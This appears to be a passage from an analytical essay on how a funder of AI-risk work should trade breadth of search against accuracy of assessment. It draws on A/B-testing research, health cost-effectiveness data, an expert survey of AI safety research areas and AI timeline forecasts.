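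One of titotal's examples shows how much money this accuracy can be worth. A funder has $100 million to spend on one of thirty interventions. She can evaluate them in-house, with an error of 200, or hire contractors who would reduce the error to 50. In titotal's simulations, the top-ranked intervention saves 85 lives per million dollars in the first case and 181 in the second. She could therefore pay the contractors up to $53 million and still save as many lives with the remaining $47 million as she would have saved with the full $100 million without them. He adds that he isn't recommending this for real endowments.

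That is almost $1.8 million per intervention. By the same reasoning, extending the list from 30 options to 1,000 would be worth at most $37 million, or about $38,000 per new option.

A fair comparison should hold the total number of assessments constant. If repeated assessments of an option have independent errors, averaging sixteen of them reduces the error from 200 to 50. Doing this for thirty options takes 480 assessments. The table shows other ways to divide those 480.

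| Options | Assessments of each | True value of the top-ranked option |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1 | 135 |
| 240 | 2 | 162 |
| 120 | 4 | 182 |
| 60 | 8 | 189 |
| 30 | 16 | 183 |
| 15 | 32 | 164 |

Assessing as many options as possible is the worst of these plans. But this result assumes that errors are independent, and two analysts who study the same intervention will often rely on the same data and assumptions. If half of the error variance is common to all assessments of an option, sixteen assessments reduce the error only to 146. The best-looking of thirty options is then worth 116 lives, less than the 135 she would get by assessing 480 options once. The best plan in this case is to make two assessments per option, which gives 140. New evidence, such as the results of a pilot project, can therefore be worth much more than another assessment of the same evidence.

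### The next assessment

The funder doesn't have to assess every option equally often. Suppose she has assessed thirty options once each, and the top two have corrected values of 91 and 72, which are the averages for first and second place. As calculated earlier, assessing a new option once would add 0.34 lives on average.

If she assesses the leader again, she should move its corrected value a sixth of the way towards the new estimate:

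new corrected value = 91 + (new estimate − 91) / 6

The weight is a sixth because the leader's true value still has a variance of 8,000 after the first assessment, while the error in the second has a variance of 40,000. The runner-up moves ahead if the new estimate is below about −23, which happens 30% of the time. Averaged over all outcomes, the chance to switch is worth 7.0 lives, about twenty times as much as assessing a new option. Assessing the runner-up again is worth the same, because she would learn as much about the gap between the two. If half of the error variance is common to both assessments of an option, the second assessment is still worth 2.4 lives.

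One assessment of a new option adds so little because it rarely provides enough evidence to rank that option above the leading one. Four assessments of the same new option would add 3.3 lives, nearly ten times as many as one assessment.

*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) finds the same pattern for a firm that tests a new idea before deciding whether to adopt it. (A/B tests are the randomised product tests described earlier.) In the paper's example, the firm has 1,000 business units and expects the idea to reduce revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Testing the idea on one unit gives a result whose error has a standard deviation of 30 points. The firm would then adopt the idea only if the corrected value rose by about six of its own standard deviations, so the test is practically worthless.

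Each additional unit tested adds more value than the one before it until the test covers about 18 units, and less after that. If testing all 1,000 units would cost 1% of revenue, the best test uses 110. If it would cost 5%, the firm should reject the idea without a test. Testing only a handful of units is not the best choice at any price.

### Why a heavy tail can favour small tests

Very heavy tails can reverse this conclusion. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) considers a firm with many ideas for improving its product and a limited number of users to test them on. The firm can run a few large tests or many small ones, and it adopts every idea with a positive corrected value. The paper finds that many small tests are best if the tail of idea quality is very heavy, and a few large ones if it isn't too heavy.

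An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), draws the dividing line by whether the third moment exists, that is, whether the average of the cubed value is finite. For a Pareto tail, this requires α to be above 3.

The draft gives a rough argument for this number. Let u be the number of users in each test and σ/√u the standard error of the result. Suppose the firm adopts only ideas whose results are at least five standard errors above the mean. A normal error almost never produces such a result by itself, so these ideas are nearly all real successes. The firm will also catch almost every idea that is truly more than seven standard errors above the mean. The value of a test is therefore roughly proportional to the total value of the ideas beyond that point:

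∫ x × x^(−(α + 1)) dx, from 7σ/√u to infinity

This integral is proportional to u^((α − 1)/2). If the firm halves the size of its tests and tests twice as many ideas, it multiplies its total gain by

2 × (1/2)^((α − 1)/2) = 2^((3 − α)/2)

The total gain rises by 41% at α = 2, doesn't change at α = 3, and falls by 29% at α = 4.

Smaller tests miss more of the modest improvements. When the tail is very heavy, those improvements make up little of the total value, so the firm gains more by testing more ideas than it loses by missing them. They make up most of the value when the tail is lighter, and only a large test can find them.

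The formula describes small tests. The draft shows that in very large tests, the value of an additional user falls in proportion to 1/u², whatever the shape of the tail. In tests that large, the firm is unsure only about ideas whose value is close to zero, and mistakes about those ideas do little harm.

### The evidence from Bing

Azevedo and colleagues applied the model to Bing. In the 2018 draft, they started with 1,505 experiments and kept 1,466 after removing some with design or engineering problems. The average experiment ran for 11 days on about 19 million users. They measured quality mainly by the proportion of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Most changes had tiny effects on this proportion, but the largest measured gain was 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations above the average.

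Large estimates can come from a heavy tail of true effects or from noise. To account for both, the researchers fitted a model with normal errors and a Student t distribution of true effects, as in their method for correcting estimates. They estimated a tail index of 1.15, far below 3.

With that index, they calculated that a test on 1 million users would have 75% of the value of one on 20 million. If Bing tested 20% more ideas, equally good on average, on the same total number of users, its gains would rise by 18.49%. The rough formula gives similar answers, 80% and 18.4%. A later version of the fat-tails paper, as quoted in the newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, puts the rise at 17.05% and attributes 74.8% of past gains to the top 2% of ideas. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* deals with the opposite case, so its result is compatible with that of the fat-tails paper.

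Bing could test more ideas by rejecting fewer beforehand. According to the draft, about 20% of ideas in some areas fail an earlier check by human raters, and the ratings seem to predict test results poorly. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests*, describe a case where screening by judgement nearly made Bing miss a very valuable idea. In 2012, an employee proposed a new way of displaying ad headlines. It needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it a low priority. When an engineer eventually tested it, it raised revenue by 12%.

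The case for small tests depends on which results the company measures. The draft's estimated tail indices are between 0.8 and 1.3 for the four short-term measures and about 4 for the two measures of users' long-run engagement. Engineers consider the long-run measures more important, but the changes they test rarely have a detectable effect on them. The draft suggests keeping large tests for at least one long-run measure. A funder who cares about the eventual risk from AI may face a similar conflict if interventions often have large effects on measures such as papers published or officials briefed, but rarely on the risk itself.

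### Which assumptions might fail for a funder?

Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing estimates to "completely different settings such as anti-poverty interventions". AI-risk interventions differ from search-engine changes in several ways that matter for the model.

The model assumes normal, unbiased errors. Even though they ran randomised tests on millions of users, the researchers discarded experiments that showed signs of technical faults, because a few faulty results could make a light-tailed distribution of values look heavy-tailed. Small tests are useful at Bing because it can assume that a result five standard errors above the mean is a real success. A funder can't assume this if a few of her assessments are wildly wrong, as in the earlier mixture of errors.

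The model also assumes that gains add up and that the firm can adopt any number of ideas. If a funder has money for only one, the dividing line at α = 3 no longer applies, but a heavy tail can still favour a long list. Suppose she can make 10,000 assessments, each with a normal error of 10, and values follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a minimum of 1. The option she picks is worth about 177 on average if she assesses 10,000 options once each, and about 44 if she assesses 625 options sixteen times each. With normal values and errors of 200, as in the first table, the same two plans give 172 and 278 lives, so the shorter list is better.

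When errors multiply, even a very valuable option's estimate is never many standard errors clear of the others. To find the best number of assessments per option, suppose the funder has N assessments, makes k of each option and averages their logarithms. She can cover N/k options, and the variance of the error in the logarithm falls from σ² to σ²/k. With Pareto values, the true value of her choice is proportional to

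(N/k)^(1/α) × e^(−(α − 1)σ²/(2k))

The first factor falls as k rises, because the list gets shorter. The second rises, because she loses less to error. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

k = α(α − 1)σ² / 2

If a typical assessment is wrong by a factor of 2.7 (σ = 1), she should assess each option once at α = 2 and three times at α = 3. If it is wrong by a factor of 7.4 (σ = 2), the numbers rise to four and twelve. They don't depend on the size of the budget, provided the list is long. A heavier tail still favours assessing more options fewer times each, but the shift is gradual, with no threshold at α = 3.

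Finally, the Bing calculation assumes that additional ideas cost nothing and are as good as those already being tested. According to the later version, as quoted in the newsletter, the change would be worthwhile even if each experiment had a fixed cost in the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Bing can justify that cost because it applies a successful idea to hundreds of millions of users, but a funder with $10 million can't. And if she has already assessed the most promising interventions, those still on her list will probably be worse.

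### Screening in stages

Azevedo and colleagues also assume that the firm chooses the size of every test in advance. A funder can do better by assessing many options roughly and then studying only the most promising ones. Bing (2013) describes a similar practice, in which a change is tested first in a small experiment and then on about 10% of users. Fewer than a third of ideas improved their target measure, so starting every idea with a large experiment would use many users to test ideas that fail.

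In the normal model, with 480 assessments and independent errors of 200, the funder could use half of the assessments to assess 240 options once each. She could then assess each of the top fifteen another sixteen times, combine all the results and pick the option with the highest corrected value. That option is worth about 226 lives on average, compared with 189 under the best plan that treats all options equally and 204 from measuring thirty options exactly. One rough assessment is enough to show that most options are unlikely to be the best, so she doesn't have to measure them precisely.

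She should keep several finalists from the first round, because that round only sometimes ranks the best of them first. If she kept only the top option, its average value would still be 125 lives however carefully she then studied it, unless she could go back to the others.

A second stage can also be worthwhile when values have a heavy tail, depending on the kind of error. One example is a list of 10,000 options whose values follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2.

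- If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10, the leader is typically worth about 120 and the runner-up about 77. A second assessment of the leader would almost never change the funder's choice, so she should assess new options instead.
- If errors multiply, with σ = 1, the leader's corrected value is typically about 1.4 times the runner-up's. A second assessment of the leader raises the expected value of her choice by about 12%, while a new option raises it by only about 0.01%.

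In the second case, the funder should assess a long list of options once and still check the leaders before she pays anyone.

### Why the winner needs a fresh assessment

The estimate that made an option the winner tends to be too high, even after a second stage. In the staged search with 480 assessments, the winner's sixteen second-round assessments average about 267 lives, but the winner is really worth 226. The gap arises because the funder chose it partly on the strength of those assessments. If she commissions one more assessment of the winner alone, it will be right on average, because its error did not influence her choice.

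A correction based on the right prior can remove the same bias. In the simulations of *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a study of product tests at Amazon, corrected estimates were generally better than raw ones even when the prior was wrong in some ways. A fresh assessment is right on average without a prior, so it is useful to a funder who has little idea how widely true values vary. But it can be wrong by 200 lives in either direction, so she should combine it with what she already knows instead of replacing her old estimate with it.

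*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how large the bias can become when someone keeps using the same evidence. It studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, a program scored them on a fixed set of test questions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that were not used for selection.

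With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score exceeded the accuracy on the separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one setting, loops with 16 questions ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy on average, even though their scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points.

Larger selection sets did not always lead to better choices. On a question-classification task, enlarging the set from 16 to 256 raised the real gain by 10.5 points for a small model and 6.4 for a larger one, but on school mathematics the difference was too small to detect. The larger set also took sixteen times as many evaluations per candidate.

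A further experiment used GEPA, an existing program for improving instructions, with a fixed budget of 2,250 evaluations. GEPA built a pool of 91 candidates when it scored them on 16 questions, but only 9 when it used 256. On the question-classifying task, the real gains were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, because the larger pool made up for the less accurate scores. But the 16-question scores overstated the improvement by 26.5 points, while the 256-question scores understated it by 1.9. Either number of questions was enough to find good instructions, but knowing how good they were required the larger set or a separate check.

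Hu and Tang tried such a check by scoring the starting instructions and those in use after 19 rounds on 64 questions that had played no part in the selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the nominal 1,280 used to score candidates with 16 questions. The check removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

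They also tested a rule meant to improve the choices themselves, called select-then-confirm. It picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half. In full runs with 16 questions, this rule ended 1.6 points below the simple rule of accepting any higher score (standard error 1.2 points). The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment gives no sign that confirmation helped.

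There are two likely reasons. Each half contained only eight questions, so both the choice and the confirmation were very noisy. The loop also used the same questions in every round, so the confirming half was fresh only at the start. Similarly, if a funder sent every new leading option to the same second reviewer and kept only those the reviewer liked, the reviewer's biases would gradually become part of the selection.

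The simple rule may also have given some protection against harmful rewrites. When a version that scored well by luck becomes the current one, later candidates have to beat its inflated score, so the loop rejects more of them. Most later rewrites were harmful, so rejecting them was usually right. Hu and Tang find results consistent with this mechanism but don't claim to have isolated it. In one setting, they drew new questions in every round, which removes the inflated score from the next comparison, and the final gain was no higher.

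A funder's new options may be better than those rewrites, in which case she would lose more by sticking with a leading option she has overestimated. She can avoid this by reassessing the leading option whenever a new one looks almost as good, using the same method for both and evidence she hasn't yet used to choose between them.

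## How heavy are the tails of values and errors in practice?

A funder's gain from searching depends on how widely true values and errors vary. The best data on both come from global health, where researchers can count deaths and illnesses. Nobody has measured how much any intervention has reduced AI risk, so an AI-risk funder has to rely on expert ratings, rough cost-effectiveness models and funders' reviews of their own grants.

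### Estimates from health and social policy

Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, compared estimates for 108 health interventions from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. The estimates are in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which combine years of life lost with years lived in poor health. They range from 0.02 DALYs averted per $1,000, for surgery for an AIDS-related cancer, to 300, with a median of 5. The best intervention is 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. 80,000 Hours puts these ratios at about 10,000 and 50, and the second is close to the average ratio to the median among the top 2.5% of interventions. If someone funded all 108 equally, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefits.

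80,000 Hours then looked for the same pattern in other collections of estimates. The table shows the larger ones.

| Collection | Top 2.5% relative to median | Top 2.5% relative to mean | Standard deviation of the logarithm | Lognormal spread that matches the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, poor countries (2nd edition) | 52 | 11 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Health, poor countries (3rd edition) | 38 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
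| World Health Organization, average costs | 25 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| World Health Organization, incremental costs | 93 | 16 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Public health, UK | 120 | 15 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| US social policies with positive effects | 68 | 16 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The fourth column converts the published figures to natural logarithms. The last column gives the standard deviation that a lognormal distribution would need to produce the ratio in the second column. In the health collections, the last column's values are lower than the fourth's because a long tail of very poor interventions widens the overall spread. The last column matters more to a searcher, who can decline to fund poor interventions. But the top 2.5% is only three interventions in Ord's data and fewer than ten in the others, so estimates based on it are rough.

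Smaller collections vary more in how far the best intervention exceeds the median. The best of 41 education interventions in poorer countries was estimated at about 220 times the median, the best of about 20 climate policies at 18 times, and the best UK education interventions at only 2.3 times. 80,000 Hours thinks most of the distributions look closer to lognormal than to normal, but notes that it is hard to tell a lognormal from a power law.

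It also answers Hanson's objection that Vivalt's estimated effects were close to normally distributed. Those data measured how much each programme changed its own outcome, so a 20% reduction in colds would count the same as a 20% reduction in cancer. They also left out costs, which often differ by factors of ten or more. In the collections where 80,000 Hours could check, dividing effects by costs widened the spread.

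### How much of this spread is error?

All these figures describe estimates, and error adds to their spread, so the true values probably vary less than the table suggests. Ord allowed for this by supposing that the best intervention was a tenth as good as estimated and the worst ten times as good as estimated. The best would still be 150 times as good as the worst.

Insecticide-treated bed nets show how large the errors can be. In the 2006 data, nets ranked eighth, at 90 DALYs per $1,000. 80,000 Hours calculates that GiveWell's 2022 estimate amounts to about 6, which is 15 times lower. Deworming started at 333. GiveWell later put it roughly level with nets, which implies a more than fiftyfold fall, although 80,000 Hours describes it as about tenfold. Both programmes still looked good after years of scrutiny, so the original ranking contained some information.

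The reliability implied by the bed nets depends on how much the same scrutiny would have lowered the estimate for the median intervention, which nobody measured. The first estimate for nets was 18 times the median. If the median intervention really does avert 5 DALYs per $1,000, nets are now only 1.2 times the median, and shrinking the logarithm of the ratio that far implies a reliability of about 0.06. If the same scrutiny would have reduced the median to 1 DALY per $1,000, nets are still six times the median and the reliability is about 0.6. In the second case, much of the original error was common to all the estimates and didn't affect their ranking. Some of the fall in the estimate for nets may also be real, because funders have used up the best places to distribute nets.

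80,000 Hours combines this evidence with other considerations and guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, instead of the 8 to 20 times in the data. For a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has standard deviation s, the ratio is

top 2.5% ÷ mean = Φ(s − 1.96) / 0.025

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Ratios of 8 to 20 correspond to s between 1.1 and 2.0, and ratios of 3 to 10 to s between 0.5 and 1.3. If the revised range describes the truly best interventions, the reliability of the estimates is about 0.2 to 0.4. If it describes what a funder gets by choosing the interventions with the best estimates, the reliability is about 0.5 to 0.7, because she will miss some of the truly best ones. 80,000 Hours uses the same range for both. Taking the two readings together, the standard deviation of the errors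 in the logarithm is between about 0.8 and 1.5, so a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of two to four and a half.

This range is based on one organisation's judgement, and it accounts for more than estimation error. For instance, childhood vaccination was among the best interventions in the data, but a new funder can't choose it because international agencies already pay for most of it.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. The collections mostly leave out research and lobbying, because trials can't easily measure them, yet some of philanthropy's greatest successes came from such work. 80,000 Hours guesses that including them would widen the gap between the best and the mean by another factor of 2 to 10, but says openly that no data support this figure.

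### The spread a searcher can use

Even perfect measurements of past results would overstate how much a search can gain. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a lottery in which 1,000 people buy tickets and one wins. The payoffs differ enormously, but every ticket was worth the same before the draw, so nobody could have gained by studying the tickets.

Call an intervention's expected value, given everything one could have learned in advance, its prospect. Then

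variance of outcomes = variance of prospects + average variance due to luck

A searcher benefits only from variance in projects' prospects, meaning their expected value before the outcome is known. Suppose 1,000 projects cost the same, ten of them succeed and produce 100 units of good each, and the rest produce nothing. The successes are 100 times as good as the average project. But if half the projects had a 0.5% chance of success and the other half had a 1.5% chance, their prospects were 0.5 and 1.5 units. A funder who could tell the two groups apart perfectly would do only 50% better, on average, than one who chose at random.

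Further study can reduce estimation error but not luck. A funder who learns about values from past outcomes will therefore search too long unless she also subtracts the luck.

Smallpox eradication illustrates the difference. Ord calculates that it cost about $1.5 billion and has saved more than 100 million lives, at less than $15 each, making it more cost-effective than any intervention in his data. But as 80,000 Hours points out, success wasn't guaranteed. If the programme had only a 20% chance of success at the start, its expected cost per life saved was about $75, which is still excellent but five times the actual cost.

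### What expert ratings show about AI risk

For AI risk, the funder has no equivalent of a DALY. The largest attempt to compare research directions is a survey led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI safety and security, and 53 did so. Respondents chose the categories they knew best and rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale of 1 to 5:

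- Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- An extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The researchers called these importance and tractability, and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. Scores for the 76 areas with enough ratings run from 4.67, for a branch of theory about how AI models learn, to 21.25, for forecasting what new abilities larger models will have. The median is about 13.9, so the highest score is only 1.5 times the median.

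This doesn't show that AI-risk interventions have a light tail. A programme that would halve the risk and one that would reduce it by 2% could both get a 5 for importance, because the scale has no higher mark. Even if the best area were a thousand times as valuable as the median one, the scores could look much the same.

The survey does show how much experts disagree. The variance of the ratings, averaged over the two questions, was 0.29 among 16 raters for work on detecting hidden abilities in AI models, compared with 2.80 among 12 raters for building verifiable and robust AI systems. The latter area's promise score of 13.1 has a standard error of about 2.5, if errors in the two averages are independent. Raising or lowering the score by one standard error would move the area from 45th place to about 24th or 61st.

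Most areas had fewer raters than that. Only three people rated the top area's importance, and all gave it a 5. One more rating of 3 would have lowered its promise score to 19.1 and its rank to about fifth. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas and seven of the ten lowest had only three or four ratings for importance, compared with 16 of the 56 in between. Chance tends to produce this pattern, because averages of a few ratings vary more than averages of many. However, the same few people often rated a whole category, so the pattern could also come from harsh or generous raters, or from real differences between categories.

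Because O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people who had published papers on the listed areas, many respondents were probably rating their own field. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how much this affected the scores.

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) summarises a paper on AI security written with the research organisation RAND and informed by a second group of more than 20 experts. They ranked priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and the two top tens differed. Many of the most important priorities were also among the hardest to carry out. The 2025 survey found something similar, with control of access to AI models, for example, scoring 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability.

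Correlation between factors matters for the argument that multiplying many of them produces a heavy tail. The variance of the logarithm of a product of two factors is the sum of the variances of their logarithms plus twice the covariance of those logarithms. If more important problems tend to be less tractable, this covariance is negative, and cost-effectiveness varies less than it would if the factors were independent.

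### Cost-effectiveness estimates for outreach and training

A few people have tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI-risk projects directly. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch estimated each channel's viewing minutes per dollar and multiplied this by three subjective factors: audience quality, how well the videos conveyed their message, and how closely the message matched the evaluator's values. They said the first would normally fall between 0.1 and 100 and the second between 0.01 and 10. The third runs from −1 to 1, so a channel can count as harmful.

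On this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while advertising existing videos would buy about 8 minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality. This suggests that good channels are about 19 to 38 times as cost-effective as advertising.

But one of the creators replied that the estimate for their short videos used a cost of $24,000 instead of $8,000 and undercounted viewing by a factor of about ten. Using the creator's figures raised the result from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. This 22-fold correction is about as large as the gap between a good channel and advertising, and it comes from cost and viewing time, the easiest inputs to check. The creator also objected to a quality rating one sixtieth of that given to Robert Miles, a well-known maker of AI safety videos, since one of the creator's most popular videos was an interview with Miles.

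The creator had an interest in a higher figure, and people are more likely to complain about estimates that are too low. Even so, if errors were lognormal with σ = 1, an estimate would be too low by a factor of 22 or more only about once in a thousand. Finding such an error on a short list suggests that σ is larger, or that a few assessments are much worse than the rest, as in the mixture of errors described earlier.

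Viewing time may also be the wrong measure. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that it is a poor proxy if the videos are meant to get people to act. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses a different unit, the quality-adjusted research year, and counts only benefits to technical research. To compare a video channel with a student programme, a funder would need to know how many minutes of viewing are worth one quality-adjusted research year.

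### What funders learn by looking back

Funders can also ask which of their past grants seem to have worked. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes surveys by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. In a 2023 survey, 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, listed the four greatest influences on their careers. University groups came first with 25%, followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%. Many other influences had between 1% and 5%.

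The 25 separate influences in the published table received 426 mentions in total. The top fifth received 58% of these, and the leading influence had about nine times as many as the median one. That is less concentrated than Ord's health data, but the comparison is loose because the table combines many university groups into one category, leaves out rarely mentioned influences, and doesn't divide mentions by cost.

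The survey also couldn't reach people whom a programme had put off or failed to interest. A programme that persuaded 50 out of 100 people could therefore receive as many mentions as one that persuaded 50 out of 10,000.

Asya judged in 2021 that capacity-building grants, which bring people into the field, did several times, perhaps ten times, as much good as grants for technical AI safety research. Technical opportunities look considerably better to Asya now than they did then, and Asya acknowledges having no rigorous way to compare the two categories. A gap of three to ten times between broad categories would be a reason to search across them. But Asya chose to work in one of these categories, and the estimate may contain as much error as the individual estimates it would help to correct.

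In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund, a platform through which individuals award grants, instead used later fundraising to estimate the return on its grants to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Three Manifund grantmakers gave Apollo a total of $335,000 in 2023. Manifund infers a return of about tenfold from an estimate that Apollo raised about $20 million in 2026. But investors pay for expected profit, which may have little to do with how much risk a company removes. The return was also estimated in hindsight, and Apollo may have looked no better in 2023 than other new organisations that later achieved little.

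### Why errors are probably larger for AI risk

Even well-studied health programmes have very uncertain benefits. GiveWell estimates that bed nets in Uganda do 18 times as much good per dollar as giving cash, and it puts the middle half of the plausible range between 7 and 27 times. If its uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the natural logarithm of this multiple has a standard deviation of about 1.0. This uncertainty remains after combining the evidence with prior beliefs, so a raw estimate would be at least as uncertain. One input alone, the death rate from malaria, plausibly ranges from 0.3% to 0.9%.

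An estimate for AI risk is usually the product of several less certain inputs. If three independent inputs are each typically wrong by a factor of three, their product is typically wrong by a factor of 6.7 (σ = 1.9).

Experience won't correct these inputs as it did with bed nets. Suppose an intervention reduces the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. A trial would need about 700,000 worlds with the intervention and as many without it to detect that difference. We have only one world, and the funder would learn little about any single grant from whether a catastrophe happens in it. She can check intermediate results, such as whether developers adopted a technique, but she still has to guess at the later steps.

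Many estimates also depend on the same assumptions about how AI will develop. Suppose training programmes take five years to produce useful researchers, and an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that those researchers will arrive in time to help, when the right figure is 20%. The analyst will overestimate the value of every training programme threefold relative to policy campaigns that could work within a year, and assessing more training programmes won't reveal the mistake.

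Some interventions may increase AI risk. Even in US social policy, where evaluators can observe the results, 80,000 Hours found that about 70 of 370 programmes had negative estimated effects. One respondent to the 2025 survey worried that the top-ranked research area might also advance dangerous capabilities, and Asya accepts that capacity-building can do harm.

Misjudging the chance that an intervention will backfire can cause a very large proportional error in its estimated value. If a policy campaign has a 55% chance of reducing risk by some amount and a 45% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected value is a tenth of that amount. An analyst who puts the chance of success at 65% will estimate three tenths, three times the correct value. If the true chance is 45%, the campaign increases risk on average. A lognormal distribution can't represent a negative expected value because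 it contains only positive values.

### The ceiling on value

The tail of true values has an upper limit because no intervention can remove more than the whole risk. If the median $1 million intervention removes a ten-thousandth of the risk, no intervention of any size can do more than 10,000 times as much good.

Whether this limit affects a search depends on the shape of the tail below it. The two distributions compared earlier, a lognormal with τ = 1.5 and a Pareto with α = 1.47, agree at the top tenth and the top hundredth. If measurement is exact and each assessment costs a hundredth of the median value, the best search under the lognormal takes about 17,000 assessments. The limit barely changes this, because values near 10,000 times the median almost never occur under the lognormal. Under the Pareto, the limit cuts the average search from about 58 million assessments to about 250,000.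 It rules out the extreme values that justified most of the longer search, but even the shorter search would need more interventions than a funder could list.

A ceiling on total value doesn't limit value per dollar in the same way. If a $1,000 project could remove as much risk as the median $1 million one, it would be 1,000 times as cost-effective. A funder with millions to spend should therefore ask how much good an option could do with a realistic share of her budget. The ceiling also doesn't limit how much better AI-risk work could be than, for example, malaria nets, because that depends on how bad an AI catastrophe would be.

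Estimates have no such ceiling unless analysts impose one. Multiplying several optimistic guesses can easily imply that a project would remove more than the whole risk, in which case at least one guess must be wrong. Lowering the estimate to the ceiling would not correct it enough. In the earlier lognormal example with τ = σ = 1.5, an estimate of 10,000 times the median had a corrected value of only 175 times the median.

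### Which of the earlier models fits best?

For health, the evidence favours lognormal values with multiplicative errors over normal values with normal errors. The logarithms of true values seem to have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 1.3, with errors of similar size or somewhat larger, but the evidence doesn't rule out a Pareto tail.

The case for using the same model for AI risk is much weaker. It depends on an analogy with health and on the argument that cost-effectiveness is a product of several factors. The evidence that errors are large is more direct, and σ = 2 seems a reasonable guess. If τ is 1, an option estimated at 100 times the median has a corrected value of 3.7 times the median. If τ is 1.5, the corrected value is 11 times the median. If AI-risk interventions vary as little as the UK education interventions, whose best were about twice the median, the corrected value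 is about 1.2 times the median. The data on AI risk don't exclude any of these three possibilities.

The largest errors may also be more common than the largest values, because a ceiling limits the values, while mistakes about costs, units or the direction of an effect can change an estimate by almost any factor. If so, the earlier case applies, in which a few wild errors can put a poor option at the top of even a short list. The evidence for such errors comes from one dispute about videos and from general reasoning. A funder could get better evidence by having separate teams assess the same interventions without seeing each other's results, and recording how often their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

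## How long should a search for AI-risk interventions run?

So far, money has been the main limit on the funder's search. Time may be a tighter limit, because an AI-risk intervention has to take effect before dangerous systems arrive. If those systems are three years away and the funder spends two years looking for the ideal research programme, the programme has one year to help.

### Searching against a deadline

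Suppose that candidates arrive at a steady rate, that their values have a Pareto tail with index α, and that the funder pays for nothing until she stops searching. After t years, the best candidate is worth an amount proportional to t^(1/α). If the deadline is T years away, that candidate then has T − t years in which to do good, so she wants to maximise

(T − t) × t^(1/α)

This is the shared-budget problem with years in place of dollars, and it has the same solution:

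t = T / (α + 1)

With a three-year deadline, she should search for one year at α = 2 and for nine months at α = 3.

In reality nobody knows the date. At the opposite extreme from a fixed deadline is one that is equally likely to arrive at any moment, however long the funder has already waited. Let M be the expected wait. The chance that the deadline hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−t/M), and if it hasn't, the expected wait is still M. She therefore maximises

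M × e^(−t/M) × t^(1/α)

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(αt) = 1/M, so

t = M / α

If the deadline is random, with an expected wait of ten years, the optimal search at α = 2 lasts five years, compared with 3.3 years for a fixed ten-year deadline. The search is longer because a random deadline sometimes comes very late, and because the expected remaining wait is still ten years if the deadline hasn't arrived after a year of searching. But the deadline has a 39% chance of arriving during those five years, before the funder has paid for any intervention.

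She can improve on this by setting a reservation value and stopping at the first candidate that reaches it. At α = 2, that raises the expected good by about 32%. The deadline now interrupts half of her searches. Including those, her search still lasts five years on average.

### Forecasts as deadlines

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system such that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028 or 2029. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,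 published a research note titled *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord puts his median for AI that transforms the world at 2038. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, cites a median of 2050 from an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

The table treats each forecast as a fixed deadline and counts years from 2026.

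| Forecast | Years left | Search at α = 2 | Search at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: 2027 | 1 | 4 months | 3 months |
| Hassabis: 2028 or 2029 | 2 to 3 | 8 to 12 months | 6 to 9 months |
| METR: 2032 | 6 | 2 years | 18 months |
| Ord: 2038 | 12 | 4 years | 3 years |
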